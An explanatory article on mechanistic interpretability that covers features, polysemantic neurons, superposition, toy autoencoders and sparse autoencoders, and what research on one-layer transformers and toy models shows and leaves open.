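# One-layer transformers and autoencoders as simplified models for studying features, and their limits

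## Features, neurons and the reasons for studying small models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks by working out, from the numbers inside a trained model, which computations produce its outputs. It mainly studies large language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants, but several of its central ideas come from two much smaller systems. A toy autoencoder is a network, often with only a few dozen units, that learns to compress and restore invented data. A one-layer transformer is a language model that learns from ordinary text but has only one layer, while a large model has dozens. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known studies of these two systems in 2022 and 2023, and much of the field now uses their vocabulary.

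### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token first becomes a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score per possible next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate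 only through it.

A full transformer block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the information it reads from those positions, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. Without attention, a model could not use earlier context. For example, a transformer with no layers can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on the words before "Barack".

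The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through an activation function, and multiplies the results by another matrix to return to the stream's width. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Small research models often use the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

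Training adjusts all these matrices to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss for a token is ln 2, about 0.69, if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it gave it a probability of one. Autoencoders usually train on mean squared error instead, which is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and their target values.

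The activation function makes a neuron more than an arbitrary coordinate. One could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect any single dimension of the stream to mean something. The same rotation doesn't work on neurons, because ReLU acts on each of them separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes with this special status a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for such axes. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

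### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons come close to representing a single thing. The image classifier Inception v1, for example, has neurons that detect curves, which researchers have studied in great detail. But it also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If every neuron represented one thing, much of interpretability would consist of labelling neurons.

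Neurons that respond to a single feature, called monosemantic neurons, seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active on a token therefore tells us very little about the token. Following the neuron's effect on the output doesn't help much either, because it has the same output weights in all four contexts. A neuron like this is called polysemantic.

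The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label GPT-2's neurons automatically. GPT-4 produced short explanations that captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or under 2 percent. The rest are not necessarily all polysemantic, because GPT-4 may have labelled some poorly and others may have a single meaning that is hard to put in a sentence.

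### What counts as a feature

The natural response is that neurons are the wrong unit and researchers should look for features instead. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean, a clause describing music, or a token referring to Martin Luther King. A precise definition has been hard to find. Elhage and colleagues proposed three candidates in the toy-model paper and tentatively chose one.

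The broadest proposed definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Korean text is then a feature, but so are "Korean text or an HTTP request" and the whole firing pattern of the neuron with four contexts, which would make that neuron monosemantic by definition. Elhage and colleagues object that this definition loses what prompted the term. Cat and car look like basic units that recur in separately trained models, whereas cat-plus-car looks like a mixture of the two.

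One could instead define a feature as a property that humans understand. This would include cat and car and exclude the mixture, as intended, but it would also make the definition depend on human knowledge, which is awkward when it is supposed to be about the network. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, had found a chemical structure that no chemist has described, that structure would not count as a feature until people understood it, however heavily the system relied on it.

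Elhage and colleagues wrote with one candidate definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because good enough vision models keep forming curve detectors. Korean text qualifies if a larger model would give it its own neuron, even though it shares one in the small model. AlphaFold's undescribed structure can also qualify. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since nobody has the sufficiently large network, and it rests on the hope that neurons become less polysemantic as networks grow. Bricken and colleagues later gave a reason to doubt that hope for language models: training on cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons.

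Day-to-day research mostly goes by a geometric notion. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, which keeps the human observer and adds a claim about format. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of activations at some point in the model, the claim is that

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b},$$

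where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Only the step from features to activations has to be linear here. The step from text to features can be as complicated as the network allows.

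A direction that predicts a property is not always a feature in the intended sense. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with a code for four shapes in four colours that has one neuron for each of the sixteen combinations. A linear readout can detect "red" by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red shapes, yet it seems wrong to say that this code has a feature for red.

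Researchers have not settled how far the geometric picture holds. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that the toy autoencoder in effect defines a feature as a direction, so its behaviour can't count as independent evidence that features in language models are directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studied features in the large model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the theory as useful in practice but not much tested, and finds it quite plausible that some features occupy higher-dimensional surfaces. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in separately trained models favoured the first view.

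### Superposition, and how it differs from polysemanticity

The coloured shapes also show why a network might not have a separate neuron for each feature. With one neuron per colour and one per shape, eight neurons cover the sixteen combinations. Four neurons are enough if each combination has its own on-off pattern, just as four bits can encode sixteen numbers. Olah describes an intermediate code in which neurons A and B firing together mean green, and D and E firing together mean square. Each neuron helps represent several colours or several shapes, so a colour or shape is identified by which neurons fire together.

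In the general case, called superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not fully orthogonal. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If two features have unit directions with a dot product of 0.1, a readout of one gives 0.1 when it is absent and the other is fully active. When features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent most of the time, such errors rarely add up, and a ReLU with a slightly negative offset can set the small ones to zero. Sparsity therefore makes superposition worthwhile despite the interference, and the toy autoencoder shows that ordinary training produces it.

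Elhage and colleagues write the feature directions as the columns of a matrix $W$ and define the representation as being in superposition if $W^TW$ is not invertible. If $n$ features share $m$ dimensions and $n > m$, $W^TW$ is never invertible, because it is an $n \times n$ matrix of rank at most $m$. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) instead applies the word to any two features whose dot product is not zero. Two features 80 degrees apart in a plane would count under this definition, although the plane has room for both and $W^TW$ is invertible. More commonly, superposition means that there are more features than dimensions.

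Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to several features. Superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, would explain it, and researchers often conflate the two. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features along the perpendicular directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The features don't interfere with each other and there are as many dimensions as features, yet the first neuron responds to both.

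A network's neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Training may settle on a solution that works well but mixes features unnecessarily. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports work on this "incidental" polysemanticity and adds that random dropout during training or correlations in the data can push features to share neurons. Mixing can also come from the calculation itself. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a small network that has to multiply $x$ by $y$. It can do this using the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$, in which case its neurons respond to both inputs even though there are only two features.

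Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream and word embeddings have no privileged basis, so they have no neurons in the strict sense, but either can hold more features than dimensions.

Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in language models comes from superposition. The guess in the forum post is a substantial fraction, though the post acknowledges that the alternatives have not been demonstrated in a real model. Bricken and colleagues did train models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Extracting interpretable features from a layer does not show that superposition is present, because, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the usual methods can also extract such features where there is no superposition.

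### Two kinds of autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate representation. Researchers in this area use the term for two kinds of network with nearly opposite purposes.

Researchers study the toy autoencoder itself to see how it represents features. Its input is an invented list of feature values, most of them zero. Its middle layer is narrower than the list, so it must drop some features or make them share dimensions. Because the researchers chose the features, they can check exactly which ones the layer kept and how it represents them.

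The sparse autoencoder is an instrument. Its input is the activations of some other model, for instance the 512 neuron activations of a one-layer transformer on a single token, and its middle layer is usually wider than the input. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 up to 131,072 units. Training pushes most of these units to zero on any given token, in the hope that each of the few active ones corresponds to one feature. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes feature activations $\mathbf{f}$ and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

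$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Over a set $X$ of activation vectors the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in X} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 .$$

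The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the feature activations, so every active feature increases the loss, and $\lambda$ controls the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking $\mathbf{f}$ and enlarging $W_d$ to compensate.

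Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for this problem but chose the sparse autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of data points and partly because it is weak. A stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas a sparse autoencoder has about the same computational power as an MLP layer. One limitation is that the autoencoder's loss does not include the language model's output, so a dictionary could in principle describe patterns in the text that the model does not use. Researchers therefore also have to switch features off and see whether the model's predictions change.

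### The argument for small models

The case for spending effort on systems this small rests on four premises:

1. In a large model nobody knows the true features in advance, and the space of internal states is too large to search.
2. Small models show the same phenomenon.
3. Researchers can examine a small model completely and cheaply.
4. What they learn there carries over to large models.

Large models are hard to study for two reasons, and small models don't help equally with both. The first is that the true features of a large model are unknown, so when a method reports a direction for Korean text, there is no known answer to check it against. The toy autoencoder provides known features, but the one-layer transformer doesn't, because it learned from real text and its features are as unknown as those of any other language model. The second reason is size. Even if neurons could only be on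 or off, a single layer of 512 would have about $10^{154}$ possible states, far too many to enumerate. Features are supposed to make enumeration unnecessary, because a list of independent features grows only in proportion to their number, while the number of states they can combine to form grows exponentially.

Small models show the same phenomenon, at least on the surface. The neuron with four contexts comes from a one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues list several ways the toy networks match real ones. For example, both can have clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. The toy networks also fit the rise of polysemanticity in the later layers of Inception v1, where one would expect features to be rarer. Researchers already knew these facts when they built the toy networks, so matching them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware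 Interpretability* calls the toy autoencoder a model organism, a system that researchers designed to encourage superposition. It can establish that superposition occurs in a trained network, but not how much of it a large language model contains.

Small models take little compute to train. For one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a thousand copies of a five-neuron network at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. It is less clear that a small language model can be understood completely. Researchers had made good progress on one-layer transformers with only attention, but Bricken and colleagues describe the version with an MLP layer as "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

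The assumption that lessons from small models carry over to larger ones had the least support at the outset, and the researchers acknowledged this. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of neuron types to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns and training dynamics they had found. Bricken and colleagues noted that features in a one-layer transformer act almost linearly on the logits, because no further layer stands in between. This makes the features' effects easy to read, but it also makes the features themselves more likely to be linear, so it is less certain that the findings apply to models with many layers. Bricken and colleagues were somewhat reassured because other groups had used the same method to find interpretable linear features in multilayer transformers.

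## The toy autoencoder: a model of superposition with known features

Elhage and colleagues built the toy autoencoder to find out whether ordinary training can produce superposition. It can if the features are sparse enough. The network is simple enough that one can work out much of the reason by hand.

### The set-up

The network's input is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, each of which is the value of one feature. Every feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses $\mathbf{x}$ into a hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$ of only $m$ numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

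$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TW\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, so the entry of $W^TW$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$, which is the amount that feature $j$ adds to the output for feature $i$ when feature $j$ is fully active. Training lowers the squared error, weighted by a number $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

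$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The input represents the activations of an imagined larger network, rather than text or an image. This larger network has a separate neuron for every feature, such as a floppy ear or a token that refers to a particular famous person. The hidden vector represents the smaller network that researchers can observe. If the superposition hypothesis is right, real networks approximately simulate much larger and sparser ones. The toy autoencoder tests how much of the larger network's activity can be recovered from a smaller space.

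Nobody knows the statistics of real features, so Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are sparse, that they far outnumber neurons, and that some reduce the loss more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector matters a great deal to a classifier that tells dog breeds apart. Their choice of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 for nonzero feature values is less justified. They call it arbitrary and note that an exponential or power-law distribution would also have been natural.

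Using one matrix twice is another simplification, which the forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains. If the columns of $W$ could all be perpendicular and of length one, $W^T$ would restore the input perfectly and the hidden layer would need no bias. That is impossible when $n > m$, but if the columns are nearly perpendicular, $W^T$ should be nearly the best choice. Sharing the matrix also makes the trained network easy to read, because a diagonal entry of $W^TW$ close to 1 means the network represents the corresponding feature, and a nonzero entry off the diagonal means two features interfere.

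If the network drops a feature, the output bias $\mathbf{b}$ lets it output that feature's average value instead. For features the network keeps, the bias can be negative, which lets the ReLU remove small interference.

### Why the linear version never uses superposition

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. This is what principal component analysis (PCA) does, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show why. The loss behaves like

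$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The sum over single features shrinks as each feature's vector approaches length one, so representing more features lowers this part of the loss. The sum over pairs grows whenever two of those vectors overlap. Once $m$ features have filled the space, any further feature has to overlap with some of them, and in a linear network, adding it never reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second.

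The ReLU changes the cost of overlapping. When features are very sparse, most inputs that aren't entirely zero have a single active feature. If that feature is $i$ and its value is 1, the interference term becomes

$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2 .$$

When only feature $i$ is active, a negative $W_j \cdot W_i$ causes no error in output $j$ if the bias is zero, because the ReLU turns the negative output into the correct value, zero. A small positive overlap also causes no error if the bias is negative enough. The model can therefore represent extra features as long as their directions point away from one another and two of them are rarely active together.

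This result depends on the loss as well as on the ReLU. Squared error penalises every output that should be zero but isn't. Suppose five unit vectors, evenly spaced in a plane, represent five features, and only one feature is active. Even without a ReLU, the active feature has the largest output, because a unit vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with each of the others. A loss based only on the active feature's output would therefore allow superposition in a linear network. It would also leave the nonzero outputs for inactive features unpenalised, and these could cause errors in any later layer that used them.

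In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense data, the network with a ReLU, like the linear one, represented only the five most important features. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, even the most important features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results.

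### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability $p = 1 - S$, and an active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1.

One option is to keep a single feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, and always output the mean of the other, $p/2$. The feature that the network keeps comes back perfectly, so the expected error is just the variance of the other one:

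$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] - \mathbb{E}[x]^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

The alternative is to store both features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and zero bias. The hidden value is then $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, with values 0.9 and 0.4 for instance, the hidden value is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two independent uniform values has a mean square of $1/6$, there are two outputs, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is

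$$p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3} .$$

Sharing gives a lower loss than keeping one feature when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$, which means $p < 4/7$, or about 0.57. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with one feature kept, about nine times as much. At $p = 0.8$, sharing gives a loss of 0.213, twice the 0.107 from keeping one feature. Dropping a feature adds loss roughly in proportion to how often that feature occurs, whereas the loss from sharing grows with how often both features occur together.

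This comparison covers only two arrangements. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, solved the case without biases exactly and found another arrangement that they had missed. When features are dense and both are important, the best solution can give them the same direction, with both weights close to $1/\sqrt{2}$, so that each output is half of the sum. With those weights the expected error is again $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as from keeping one feature and guessing the other's mean. Opposite vectors slightly longer than one also give slightly lower error than $(1, -1)$. So $4/7$ is the point where two fixed arrangements have the same expected error, and a trained network will not necessarily switch exactly there.

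Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's and the density $1 - S$ from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map has three regions, in which the network doesn't represent the second feature, stores it in superposition, or uses the whole dimension for it. The boundaries are mostly sharp. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, because the loss curves of different arrangements cross and the best arrangement jumps from one to another. McGrath's solution shows that some of the transitions are smooth, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet.

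### Fractions of a dimension

With more features the network has many more ways to share. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, which they call its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has $D_i = 1$. If two features have opposite unit vectors, the denominator is $1 + 1$, so each feature has half a dimension.

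They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. One might expect dimensionality to fall smoothly as the features become sparser. Instead, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement of vectors:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
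| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere. They do so because the loss penalizes overlaps between vectors, so if the vectors all have the same length, training has to spread them out over a sphere.

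The network usually builds larger arrangements from smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. When it represents five features in three dimensions, for instance, three of them form a triangle in a plane, with $2/3$ of a dimension each, and the other two form an opposite pair on the axis perpendicular to it, with $1/2$ each. The triangle and the pair do not interfere with each other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives an example with the same numbers, where a model represents "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The paper argues that treating these as five independent directions loses information, and it develops tools for describing how all the features interfere together instead of comparing them two at a time.

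The shapes persist under some irregularity in the data. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon sparser, its neighbours moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. During training, features often jump from one dimensionality to another, and the loss drops suddenly when they do. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps like these.

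Elhage and colleagues also found a possible link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. When features overlap, an attacker can disturb one output by slightly changing many other features. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition, and Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the effect in real networks is due to superposition.

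"Toy Models of Superposition" describes the geometry as seeming "too elegant to be true" and says it is probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy network.

### How training divides up capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain how dimensions are divided among features by treating capacity as a limited resource. A feature's capacity, which they define by a formula equivalent to $D_i$, lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss faster than this shared rate even at capacity 1, and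 it gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss more slowly.

Features therefore share dimensions when additional capacity has diminishing returns, because it is then better to spread capacity over many features. If each increase in a feature's capacity makes the next one more valuable, the best allocation gives every feature either a whole dimension or none.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than features. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The answer depends on the features' kurtosis, a statistic that is high for variables that are usually near zero and occasionally large. Features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and then uniform on an interval centred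 on zero, has a kurtosis of $9/(5p)$, so sharing requires $p < 0.6$. This threshold happens to be close to the $4/7$ of the two-feature case, although the networks perform different tasks.

Whether a feature gets its own dimension also depends on its importance. In an example with six features and three neurons, five of the features are equally important. The sixth gets its own dimension, at any level of sparsity, if it is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others.

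In both kinds of network, very important features tend to get their own dimension, unimportant ones get none, and those in between share dimensions if they are sparse. But in the toy autoencoder, capacity stays close to one half over a wide range of conditions, because features pair up in opposite directions. In the network of Scherlis and colleagues, capacity changes steadily from 0 to 1, and the features that share dimensions all belong to one large group with no regular shapes.

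The difference matters for interpretability because one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes just a few features if they interfere only in small groups, whereas in one large group every neuron mixes many. Changing the task and activation function is enough to remove the pentagons and tetrahedra, so they are not a general property of superposition.

### From storing features to computing with them

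The basic toy autoencoder only stores features and has no activation function in its hidden layer, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues added them by changing the hidden layer to $\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x})$. In networks with ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half of the time. When features were active between about 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons were still monosemantic and the other two encoded three features between them. Below 4%, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

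Elhage and colleagues admitted that this variant has a problem, which they called "a significant mark against studying this toy model". The task is still to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU doesn't help the network, and training leads the network to bypass it. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes all the biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. If there is no bias but there are many features, the network produces a similar offset by averaging over them. Elhage and colleagues kept the network very small partly for this reason.

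They therefore turned to a task that requires the ReLU, which is to output the absolute value of every feature. Features now range from $-1$ to 1, and the network has separate matrices for its two steps:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{y}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, so without superposition the network could do this for only 20 features.

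On dense data and at a density of 0.3, each neuron represented one feature. At 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented the less important features, while most of the others remained monosemantic. At 0.001, all of them were highly polysemantic. Many neurons in the intermediate range had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so they would look monosemantic from their strongest activations. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, where some neurons appear to have one meaning until someone examines their weaker activations.

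Elhage and colleagues worked out how two features share a neuron in one network. The neuron reads feature $a$ with weight 2 and feature $b$ with weight $-\tfrac12$, and writes to their outputs with weights $\tfrac12$ and 2 respectively. If $b = -1$ and $a = 0$, the neuron's activation is $\tfrac12$. It then adds the correct value of 1 to the output for $b$ and only $\tfrac14$ to the output for $a$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the activation is 2, which gives the correct 1 for $a$ but a false 4 for $b$. Another neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting the output for $b$ whenever $a$ is positive. This makes the total for $b$ negative, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. The network thus directs nearly all the interference to the output for $b$ and removes it there.

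The experiment shows that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues left open whether the absolute value is a typical computation. In this task, each output depends on only one input, so the network never has to combine two features, but a language model must do so when a word's meaning depends on its context.

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition, the mixture of neuron types and the link to adversarial examples might carry over to real networks. They doubted that the geometry would, and the experiments that follow support that doubt, because the same network produces different geometry when the data changes.

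### Limited data and memorised examples

Elhage and colleagues could generate as much data as they liked, so memorising particular examples would not have helped their networks. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets of $T$ examples. The data had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, so about ten were active in each example. The hidden layer usually had two dimensions. They also rescaled every example to length one, which makes memorisation easier.

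With few training examples, the columns of $W$ had no visible pattern, but the examples' hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with $T$ corners. The network was therefore storing whole examples in superposition instead of features. Henighan and colleagues call these datapoint features, and contrast them with generalising features, which also help on new data. On large datasets, the network represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others.

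In between, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean pattern, and the error on new data rose before it fell. Machine learning researchers call this double descent, where more data makes a model worse over some range. Henighan and colleagues also found it in networks with more hidden dimensions.

Independent replications found the same overall pattern but different numbers. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found that generalising features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and could not explain the difference. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, did not move the transition to generalising features. In networks with two hidden dimensions, the transition came when each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the dataset, whatever the sparsity, though the pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions. Marius Hobbhahn,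 then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, found double descent with a tenth as many features, and with other loss functions.

A network can also memorise some examples while still learning features that generalise. In one of Jermyn's runs, one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network memorised it and represented four features instead of five.

If something similar happens in language models, some of the directions they represent could correspond to particular passages of text instead of general properties. Memorised passages seem well suited to superposition, because a model processes only one at a time, so they can't interfere. But Henighan and colleagues chose extreme sparsity and a tiny hidden layer to make the effect as strong as possible, and left open whether it explains memorisation in real models.

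### Correlated features and clumps

The toy model's least realistic assumption is probably that features are independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same image, and words about Christmas tend to appear near "December".

Elhage and colleagues found that the way the network arranges correlated features depends on how much room it has. With enough room, it gives features that occur together perpendicular directions. With less room, it places them side by side, and with less still, it merges them and represents only their average. It gives features that never occur together opposite directions, since their interference then doesn't increase the loss. In a network with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions, the features within each set were almost perpendicular, and superposition occurred only between the sets.

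Correlations also affect whether separately trained networks arrive at the same arrangement. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class directions in ten networks trained from different random starting points at each setting. With six uncorrelated classes in two dimensions, the angles in different networks had an average correlation of only 0.18, so chance largely determined which classes ended up close together. The average rose to 0.47 when the inputs were correlated in pairs and to 0.92 when correlations spanned all the inputs. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it rose from 0.17 without correlations to 0.80 with correlations across all inputs.

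*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the regular shapes that features form in the toy autoencoder with their arrangement in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. In the transformer, related features clustered together instead of spreading out to keep their overlaps small. Even spacing makes sense if all confusions between features are equally harmful. But in a language model, confusing two related features probably does less harm than confusing unrelated ones, because related features tend to make similar words likely.

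Prieto and colleagues tested whether correlations alone could produce clumps by replacing the toy autoencoder's invented data with real text. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words like "the". Its value is 1 if the word occurs in a stretch of twenty lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. The researchers still know every feature, but the correlations now come from actual writing. They call this set-up Bag-of-Words Superposition, and suggest that the set-up could also be used to test sparse autoencoders.

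With only 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but adding weight decay brought them back. The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order.

Prieto and colleagues attribute these patterns to what they call constructive interference. In the original toy autoencoder, any contribution from one feature to another's output is an error. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, their directions can overlap so that "December" raises the output for "Christmas", which is usually correct. When "December" occurs without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false signal. Reconstruction of the word "Beatles" depended heavily on this interference. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. Including the surrounding words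 improved its reconstruction in 81 percent of the test samples that contained it.

Weight decay favours this solution because it needs smaller weights. To filter out interference, a network needs a vector of roughly length one for every feature, so the total squared length is about equal to the number of features. If the data vary mainly along $m$ shared directions, a network can reconstruct the data with a total squared length of only $m$.

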